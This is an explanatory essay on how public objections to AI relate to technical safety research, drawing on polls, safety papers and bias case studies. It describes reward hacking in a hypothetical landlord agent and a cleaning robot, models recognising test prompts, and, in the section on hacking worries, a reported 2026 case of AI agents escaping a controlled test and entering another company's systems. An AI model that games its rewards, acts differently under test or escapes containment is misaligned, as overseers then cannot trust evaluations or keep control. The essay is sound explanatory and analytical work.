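# Public objections to AI and how they relate to technical safety concerns

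## What do critics of AI and safety researchers each worry about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as writing or translating. Most of the current argument is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit.

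AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with highly capable systems. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. Researchers disagree about where one field ends and the other begins. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias, privacy and economic harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) has instead narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

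Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a fair point that a wide definition of safety obliges funders and governments to judge each effort on its merits. But such a definition is less useful for comparing objections, because it counts every objection as a safety concern and doesn't explain what, if anything, a biased lending program has in common with a system that evades its overseers.

### The objections, by what is wrong

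Some people object to unfair treatment. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how a system treats groups of people that its purpose does not justify, and a person harmed by an automated decision may have no way to contest it. Others object to the loss of livelihoods, which can happen even when a system works properly. Translators, for example, have more reason to object as the system gets better at translating.

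Some objections to AI concern deception and dependence. Criminals use AI to produce material for fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent. Chatbots can also mislead people by inventing facts. And people may come to rely on AI too heavily, for example by no longer checking its output at work, or by talking to a "companion" app instead of other people.

Other objections concern what AI development consumes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes harms of production: poorly paid workers label large amounts of sometimes graphic material, developers of facial recognition collect millions of faces, and the computing uses energy. Artists whose pictures went into training data without their consent make a similar complaint. Much of this harm happens before anyone uses the model, so improving its answers would not undo it.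 Better answers would also not satisfy critics who object to concentrated power, since a handful of companies may still own a fair and truthful system.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues call this active loss of control and distinguish it from a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they are no longer in charge. A related hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, holds that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. The most severe concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour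 in time. Based on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that year could not yet bring about such a loss of control, but this finding will soon be out of date.

### How developers train a model, and what makes it an agent

A language model starts as a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units connected in layers. The strengths of the connections are called weights. Developers collect text from across the internet, filter it and feed it to the network, which predicts the next piece of text. A training program compares the prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. Developers repeat this over an immense number of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. The trained network is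 called a base model.

A base model is trained to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions helpfully. They may give it good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards some outputs and penalises others. When the reward comes from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to produce more of the kind of answer they prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can judge the output by checking whether a result is correct or a piece of code works.

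Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that human feedback is useful because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. But they can also be fooled by a bad answer. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them, plausibly has the same cause.

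Nobody writes the rules that a finished AI model follows. Training produces them as patterns in the model's weights, and developers cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. This matters for nearly every objection to how AI behaves, because developers usually cannot fix a prejudiced or disobedient answer by deleting a line of code.

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model with added software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the means to run programs. It makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and takes another step, with little or no human help. If a chatbot makes a mistake in a holiday itinerary, the traveller may notice it before booking. An agent can buy the tickets itself, so its mistake may cost money before anyone checks.

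### How a measure parts company with a goal

A hypothetical landlord receives 100 complaints about broken boilers and trains an AI agent to handle them. He wants working boilers, but those are hard to count from an office, so he rewards the agent for each complaint closed within a day. That number used to be a good measure because his caretaker closed a complaint only after repairing something.

During training, the agent tries two ways of handling 100 complaints about boilers. When it sends a plumber each time, it closes 60 complaints within the day, and 95 boilers end up working. When it tells every tenant to switch the boiler off and on again and marks the complaint as resolved, it closes all 100, but only 20 boilers work. Under the landlord's reward, the stock reply earns 100 points and sending a plumber earns 60, even though the stock reply leaves 75 more households without heating.

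Closed complaints are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The agent's stock reply is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The landlord might add a satisfaction rating, but the agent might then learn to ask for it right after sending a friendly message, before the tenant has tried the boiler. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose designer notices that it uses more bleach when it cleans more. The designer rewards it for using bleach, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. A system doesn't have to be malicious or even very intelligent to behave this way, but greater intelligence may make the problem worse. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence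 that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that training rewards by mistake.

Proxies can also fail without anything gaming them. Raji and Dobbe recount how the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a system that used IBM's Watson to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the system from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles instead. The guidelines for lung cancer then changed after a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The project ended before any doctor was confident enough to use the system on actual patients.

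### The technical agenda since 2016

The paper by Amodei and colleagues did much to set the early agenda of technical AI safety. It is about accidents, which they define as cases where a designer had some objective in mind and the system nonetheless produced harmful and unexpected results. They describe five problems with the help of their imaginary robot, which cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess, and its objective mentions only the mess.
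- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost telephones, but people have no time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping, and one of them puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned its habits in an office and carries them into a factory, where they are dangerous.

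Amodei and colleagues deliberately chose an everyday example because they thought discussions of superintelligent machines were speculative and imprecise, and that the same faults could be studied experimentally in ordinary systems. They expected those faults to matter more as systems gained autonomy. They also said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and economics, but did not cover it in the paper.

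Researchers now discuss much of this as alignment, which means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways it fails. In goal misspecification, the stated goal is a poor proxy for the intended one, as it was for the landlord. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns the wrong goal from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go to that place" scored the same during training, so nobody could tell which the agent had learned.

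Oversight has become a larger worry than it was in 2016, because people must now judge work that they could not do themselves. One proposal is debate, in which a system defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have assessed the answer alone decides which side won. Testing has also become harder. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose an agent inclined to cheat, but warned that a capable agent might recognise them as traps. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, leading models regularly identified test prompts as tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

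A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents alongside the older paper, also broadened the field to include monitoring and systemic effects. The most important addition is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from the system causing harm against its user's wishes. Better alignment does not automatically reduce misuse, because a system that does what its user intends will do so for a poisoner too, unless something else stops it. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not.

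Raji and Dobbe object to the foundation of the 2016 agenda, the designer's intent, because sometimes the designer's aim itself harms other people. They cite Netflix, whose contest for a better recommendation engine exposed subscribers' private viewing records and led to a lawsuit. They also show how much a purely technical diagnosis can miss. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. This looks like a clear case of distributional shift, but American accident investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did. A case about cars proves little about language models, but the criticism of intent still applies to them, because the definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions should count.

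### How an objection can be related to a safety concern

Three questions help to compare a public objection with a technical concern. Does the harm people object to have the same cause as a safety failure? Would the same remedy help with both? Does one harm lead to the other? For a given objection, the answer may be yes to one question and no to the others.

Ethics and safety researchers can study the same problem without agreeing on its cause. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and found that both groups study misspecified requirements, opaque models and distributional shift. With distributional shift, both groups trace the problem to unfamiliar data, though ethics papers study its effect on fairness and safety papers study its effect on performance. Often, however, the two groups explain failures differently. According to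 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame social and technical arrangements that reproduce old inequities. It matters which explanation is right in a given case, because improving the objective only fixes problems that a bad objective caused.

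Causes and remedies do not match one to one. Google DeepMind's strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), groups dangers by the measures that would reduce them. Ordinary testing does much to reduce mistakes. Misuse calls for security and limits on the deployment of dangerous models, while work on misalignment begins with good oversight. "Structural" risks are a much bigger category, and each one often needs its own remedy. One tool can also help with unrelated problems. A method for looking inside a model might show a bank why the model rejects certain applicants, or show a developer that the model has recognised a test.

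One harm can also cause another that otherwise has little in common with it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove the restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons, so the attachment that critics worry about in lonely users could also weaken human control of AI. Over-reliance weakens control more directly, because human oversight is little use as a safeguard once the person stops paying attention. When a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in Florida in May 2016, the driver could have overridden the system but took no action, and investigators named over-reliance on automation among the key causes.

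Finally, an objection and a technical concern may share nothing except a word. Engineers call some of the numbers inside a neural network "biases", but these have no connection with prejudice. The difference in meaning is harder to notice with "safety" and "control". A parent who asks whether an app is safe may want to know what it shows to children, while a laboratory's safety test may measure whether a model resists being switched off. Engineers use "control" to mean the ability to adjust or halt a system, but a citizen who says that AI is out of control may mean that nobody asked her whether it should be built.

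## Which objections do people hold, and how strongly?

In an October 2026 poll, more American adults saw a high risk of hacking by AI than of any other danger they were asked about. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

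The polling company Ipsos ran this survey for ABC News and the Washington Post. It questioned 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, according to the full report, which the New Hampshire news site The Pulse of NH carried under the same title. Ipsos recruits its panel at random instead of taking volunteers, which makes this one of the sounder recent polls. The margin of error was 2 points, or 2.8 for questions asked of only half the sample.

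Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses. The parties disagreed much more about inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans rated a high risk. The gap on extinction was about half as wide, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans rating it a high risk.

Overall, 57% of respondents to the Ipsos poll called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. But when asked about AI's effect on them personally, 50% called it good and 49% called it bad. Only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, and only 13% saw a big chance of it creating many new jobs.

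This ranking covers only the risks on ABC's list, and other pollsters have asked about different ones. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 4,446 adults, in which 77% worried that someone could use AI to stir up political chaos. Respondents also worried about too many people losing work permanently (71%), people giving up human relationships for AI companions (two-thirds), and the electricity AI needs (61%).

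Privacy would probably rank near the top of any list of objections that included it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, and found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% more secure. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports on a Fox News poll in April in which 63% of voters said that AI hurts privacy and 56% that it hurts job creation.

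The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 people in June and July about AI's likely effects in 13 areas. According to its report, *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, medical research was the only area where more people expected AI to help than to do harm, by a margin of 41 percentage points.

### How concern has changed since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked nearly the same question every year since 2021: does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? In the latest round, from 22 to 28 June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age. The table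 gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so that year's figure is not strictly comparable with later ones. But Pew had dropped the description by December 2022 and got almost the same result. Concern then rose 14 points by August 2023, in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the publicity around it contributed to the rise, though a poll can't prove that.

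The overall figure has hardly changed since 2023, but only because age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The age groups are smaller than the full sample, so a change of a few points in one year may be noise, but a rise from 39% to 55% in two years is less likely to be.

Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University (2026) also found that attitudes to AI worsened this year after two years of improvement. The change was especially marked among young adults, who have grown more sceptical of AI's overall effect, how businesses use it and what it does to jobs.

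People are using AI more but have not come to like it more. In Gottfried and colleagues' Pew survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew had changed the question slightly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published in March, found that Americans used AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of the poll's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier.

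Many people who object to AI may still find it useful. They could dislike what it may do to employment or to other people, rather than how well it works. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it.

More people now also expect AI to cause job losses. In June, 71% of adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household* reports that 53% of the 4,531 adults in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI could put them or someone they lived with out of work. This worry varied little by age, sex or education.

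### The public and the experts

The best comparison of the two groups comes from a pair of surveys that Pew ran in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, covering ethics and policy as well as engineering, and contacting those who lived in the United States. The answers represent only the experts who replied, most of whom were not AI safety specialists.

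The experts were much more optimistic. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. People who make a living from a technology have good reason to expect it to benefit them, so the gap in personal expectations doesn't show that the public is wrong about how AI will affect them.

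Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same study, found that 55% of the public and 55% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI. Far fewer experts were this concerned about job losses (25%) or the loss of human connection (37%), while the public was about as concerned about jobs (56%) and connection (57%) as about bias. In both groups, more people were concerned about inaccurate information, impersonation and the misuse of personal data than about bias.

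Pew's list of worries didn't include loss of control or extinction, so we can't tell from the study whether experts rank those above bias.

The public worries more than experts about jobs partly because more of the public expects job losses. Some 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, against 39% of the experts. But the experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs, against 33% of the public. This is probably because experts think more highly of self-driving vehicles. About half of them thought that AI would drive people around better than a human does, compared with only a fifth of the public.

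The public's doubts about AI's ability went well beyond driving. For each task that Pew named, at most 26% of adults thought AI would do better than the people paid to do it. Yet most of the same sample expected AI to reduce employment. Pew asked about ability today and about jobs over 20 years, so some respondents may have expected AI to improve. Others may have expected employers to accept worse work because it costs less, and for them job loss and poor performance would be part of the same complaint. Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey who suspects that AI helped to cost her a job, told Reuters in June 2026 that people care less and less about quality.

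### Trust in companies and in government

In 2024, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This view was more common among experts at universities (60%) than among those at private companies (39%). Company employees may know of precautions that outsiders can't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their own industry. The survey doesn't show which.

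About six in ten adults still lacked confidence in AI companies in February 2026. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults in September, after several AI companies had called for a slower pace. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The two figures come from different questions, so they can't be used to measure a change in distrust.

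Most people want the government to do more to regulate AI, but they doubt it will do this effectively. In ABC's October poll, two-thirds of adults, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. People also seem to have more confidence when their own party holds the presidency. Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats in 2024, under a Democratic president, but Democrats were more sceptical by February 2026, under Donald Trump.

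### How the wording changes the answer

In ABC's poll, 57% of adults said AI is bad for society, but in Pew's February survey only 40% expected its effect to be negative. The polls were eight months apart, so the 17-point gap is probably due at least partly to how the questions were asked. Pew let people answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative (31%) or that they weren't sure (13%). Nearly everyone in ABC's poll said it was either good or bad. Pew also asked about the next 20 years, while ABC asked about AI as it is now.

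The answer options also affect what people say about jobs. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs in the United States, and 18% said it would increase. The following month, Pew asked about a 20-year period and offered "not sure" as an answer, and only 5% expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs differed much less, at 65% and 71%, so the pessimists seem to hold the firmer opinion.

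Many Americans evidently also want the United States to lead in AI, but consider safety more important. In September, YouGov questioned 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. When respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same week had to choose which mattered more, 73% chose safe development and 23% chose staying ahead of other countries.

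The same caution applies to polls about a pause. Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down. Yet UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* summarises an October CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 52% wanted companies to pause developing advanced systems until Congress had adopted safety rules. A pause until Congress acts sounds much milder than a stop, even though Congress might take years to adopt the rules.

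Question wording matters even more for extinction. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in October 2026 don't show that people have become less worried, because Reuters and Ipsos asked only whether a threat was possible, and a civilisation can collapse without everyone dying.

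Most people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't treat AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters run by the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June. About 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

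This leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. So roughly two-thirds of those who gave AI priority did not consider extinction likely, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs. Because the percentages are so small, rounding could change that fraction considerably.

The title of Jain's piece overstates the result by saying that these voters don't care. A voter with only two choices may pick the cost of living and health care because they affect her this month, or because she knows of no candidate who would do anything about extinction. But the result is a reason not to treat the 33% in ABC's poll as a movement. When a pollster names a danger and asks how serious it is, people can call it serious without weighing it against other issues. Making them choose between issues, as voters must, is a better test of how much the belief matters to them.

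### Outside the United States

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. International polls have often found warmer attitudes to AI in parts of Asia than in North America, but these comparisons depend on whom the pollster can reach. In September and October 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, including India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, for Google, which sells AI. An online sample misses people without internet access, who are much more numerous in India than in Singapore and are likely to be poorer and more rural than those who answer. A favorable result from India would therefore describe only Indians who are online, and some of the gap between two countries may come from differences in who has internet access.

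### What polls cannot show

In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios comments that research suggests a smaller share of actual job losses, but the two figures measure different things. Respondents may be mistaken about the facts, but even accurate answers could tell us little about the labour market, because many people may know the same worker. If one worker in a hundred had lost a job to AI, and each respondent knew 30 other workers at random, about 27% of respondents would truthfully say yes.

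People can state a worry about AI without having worked it out into an argument. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech news report, retells one account from the Washington Post's interviews about the October poll, that of a 33-year-old homemaker in Farmington, Missouri. AI tools had helped her through a legal dispute over housing that she could barely manage alone. But she had also mistaken AI-made videos for real ones and felt deceived, and she doesn't want her two children to use AI in place of human company. It is hard to say whether she should answer "good" or "bad" in a poll, and neither answer would record that her objections concern deception and dependence.

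The most common worry in ABC's poll, "AI hacking secure computer systems", is just as hard to interpret. It could mean criminals using AI to break into a bank, which is misuse. It could also mean AI systems breaking in without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, when they escaped a controlled test and entered another company's computers. The 73% includes people with either worry. The CBS poll in September separated the two. Most Americans worried that AI models would harm people by acting on their own, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

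Respondents may also mean different things by bias. One who is very concerned about biased decisions may be thinking of a bank that turns down black applicants, and another of a chatbot that seems to favour the other political party. Pew would count both in its 55%, but they may disagree about what an unbiased system would do.

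## Is a biased system a misaligned one?

A biased system is misaligned in the ordinary sense when it fails to do what its designers intended. But some biased systems do exactly what their designers wanted, and the harm comes from the aim itself. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the bias arose.

### How bias gets into a system

A developer may train a system on data that leave some people out. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of face-detection software that detects black faces poorly, probably because its developers trained it largely on white ones. It works badly by anyone's standard, including the developer's, and training it on more varied pictures should improve it.

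More data won't help if the data are accurate and the world they describe is unfair. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have repaid earlier loans. Kusner and Loftus point out that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for those people to repay. The bank's records may be correct and its predictions may be good, but its lending decisions still reflect the employers' prejudice. Deleting the column that records disability may change little, because other columns contain some of the same information. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, for instance, that someone's race is often easy to predict from their address.

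A developer can also choose the wrong thing to predict. A police department wants to forecast crime, but it has only arrest records, which partly reflect where its officers patrol. A company wants to find good employees, but it has only supervisors' ratings, and some supervisors are prejudiced. Arrests and ratings are proxies, like the landlord's closed complaints.

These causes often occur together. Arrests would be a decent stand-in for crime if police watched every neighbourhood equally closely, so a bad target often causes harm because the world is already unequal.

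### Medical cost in place of medical need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems apply such software to about 200 million Americans a year.

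Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but here they had its inputs, target and scores, and the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% for the programme. It referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

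Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia among black patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

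This happened because the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, which it did about equally well for both races. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the gap more likely came from things like transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treated black patients. Even a perfect forecast of spending would have underestimated how ill the black patients were.

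To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms, again without race, that differed only in what they predicted. The table shows the share of all costs and of all active chronic illnesses accounted for by the 3% of patients each algorithm rated highest, and how many of those patients were black.

| Target | Share of costs | Share of chronic illnesses | Black patients in top group |
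|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost nearly doubled the share who were black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change only on existing data and hoped to build it into a later version.

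### How close this comes to a safety failure

Safety researchers would call this goal misspecification. The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but the developer trained the software to find those who would cost the most. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly describes the case as "a misalignment between target and proxy", and adds that the software would have passed a conventional validity check.

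The two cases share more than vocabulary. The landlord's agent looked perfect as long as the landlord counted closed complaints, and the hospital's software looked unbiased as long as people compared predicted costs with actual costs. To find the problem, someone had to check something the system was not trained on, such as whether the radiator was warm or what a blood test showed. Making either system better at its assigned task wouldn't have helped, and safety researchers have the same worry about more capable systems.

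Unlike the landlord's agent, the hospital's software did not learn to exploit its measure, because it only predicted costs and had no way to change them. This is therefore misspecification without reward hacking. An agent rewarded for keeping patients' costs down might learn to discourage sick people from seeing a doctor, and the same bad measure would then do much more damage.

Human judgment did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame. But the result is a warning to anyone who relies on a person at the end of the process to catch a machine's mistakes, as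 many plans for overseeing AI do.

Repairing the target was fairly easy because the hospital had also recorded the outcome it cared about. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool that needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to compare possible targets and pick the least biased. But such a tool can only choose among outcomes that somebody has recorded, and safety researchers often want a system to pursue goals that appear in no database, such as being honest with its user.

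Whether the software failed its maker is also debatable. The programme existed partly to save money, and an insurer who wanted to know which patients would be expensive got a good prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes save money by preventing emergencies and increase some other kinds of spending, so total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money. Still, whether one calls the software misaligned depends on whether one has in mind the insurer, the doctor or the patient, who didn't buy it and probably didn't know it existed.

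### When a score cannot be fair in every sense

A better target would not have settled the argument about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an arrested person is to commit another crime. American courts have used such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) followed up more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

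Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for black and white people. In both groups, about six in ten of those rated higher risk reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that a score generally can't meet both sides' standards of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published a closely related proof in 2016.

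The proof uses three quantities. Precision is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. The detection rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with the same precision and detection rate in both groups must have a different false-positive rate in each.

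Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A 50% will reoffend, and in group B 20% will. The score's precision and detection rate are both 80% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

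Someone in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. The general formula, with p for the share of the group that will reoffend, is:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

The last two factors are the same for both groups. The first is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which produces the ratio of four.

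A court could require equal false-positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. If it set the rate at 20% in both groups and kept the detection rate, the score would flag 160 people in group B correctly and 160 wrongly, so a flag there would be right only half the time. If it set the rate at 5% in both groups and kept the precision, the score could flag only 125 people in group A, catching 100 reoffenders and missing 400.

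Better prediction reduces the harm but doesn't end the dispute. With precision and detection both at 95%, the false-positive rates fall to 5% and 1.25%, so far fewer people are wrongly flagged, but the ratio is still four to one. Only a score that made no mistakes would remove this gap, and nobody can forecast crime that well. Someone must therefore decide which errors to equalise, and technical advances will not settle that choice. A sensible choice depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. A false alarm about bail may keep a harmless person in jail, while a flag in the hospital programme brings help from a nurse, so the patients missed by the software have more reason to complain than those flagged by mistake.

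The proof doesn't fully excuse COMPAS, because it takes the difference between the groups as given. ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on official records of new offences. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the measured difference comes from policing. Better measurement would then reduce the conflict, though any real difference would still force the choice.

This is where the problem stops resembling misspecification. A developer can in principle fix a misstated goal by stating it better, but a court can't achieve all of these goals at once, however well it states each one.

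### Language models that read job applications

Employers now use language models to summarise and rank job applications. The causes of bias are harder to trace in these models than in the hospital's software, because nobody picked a single target such as cost.

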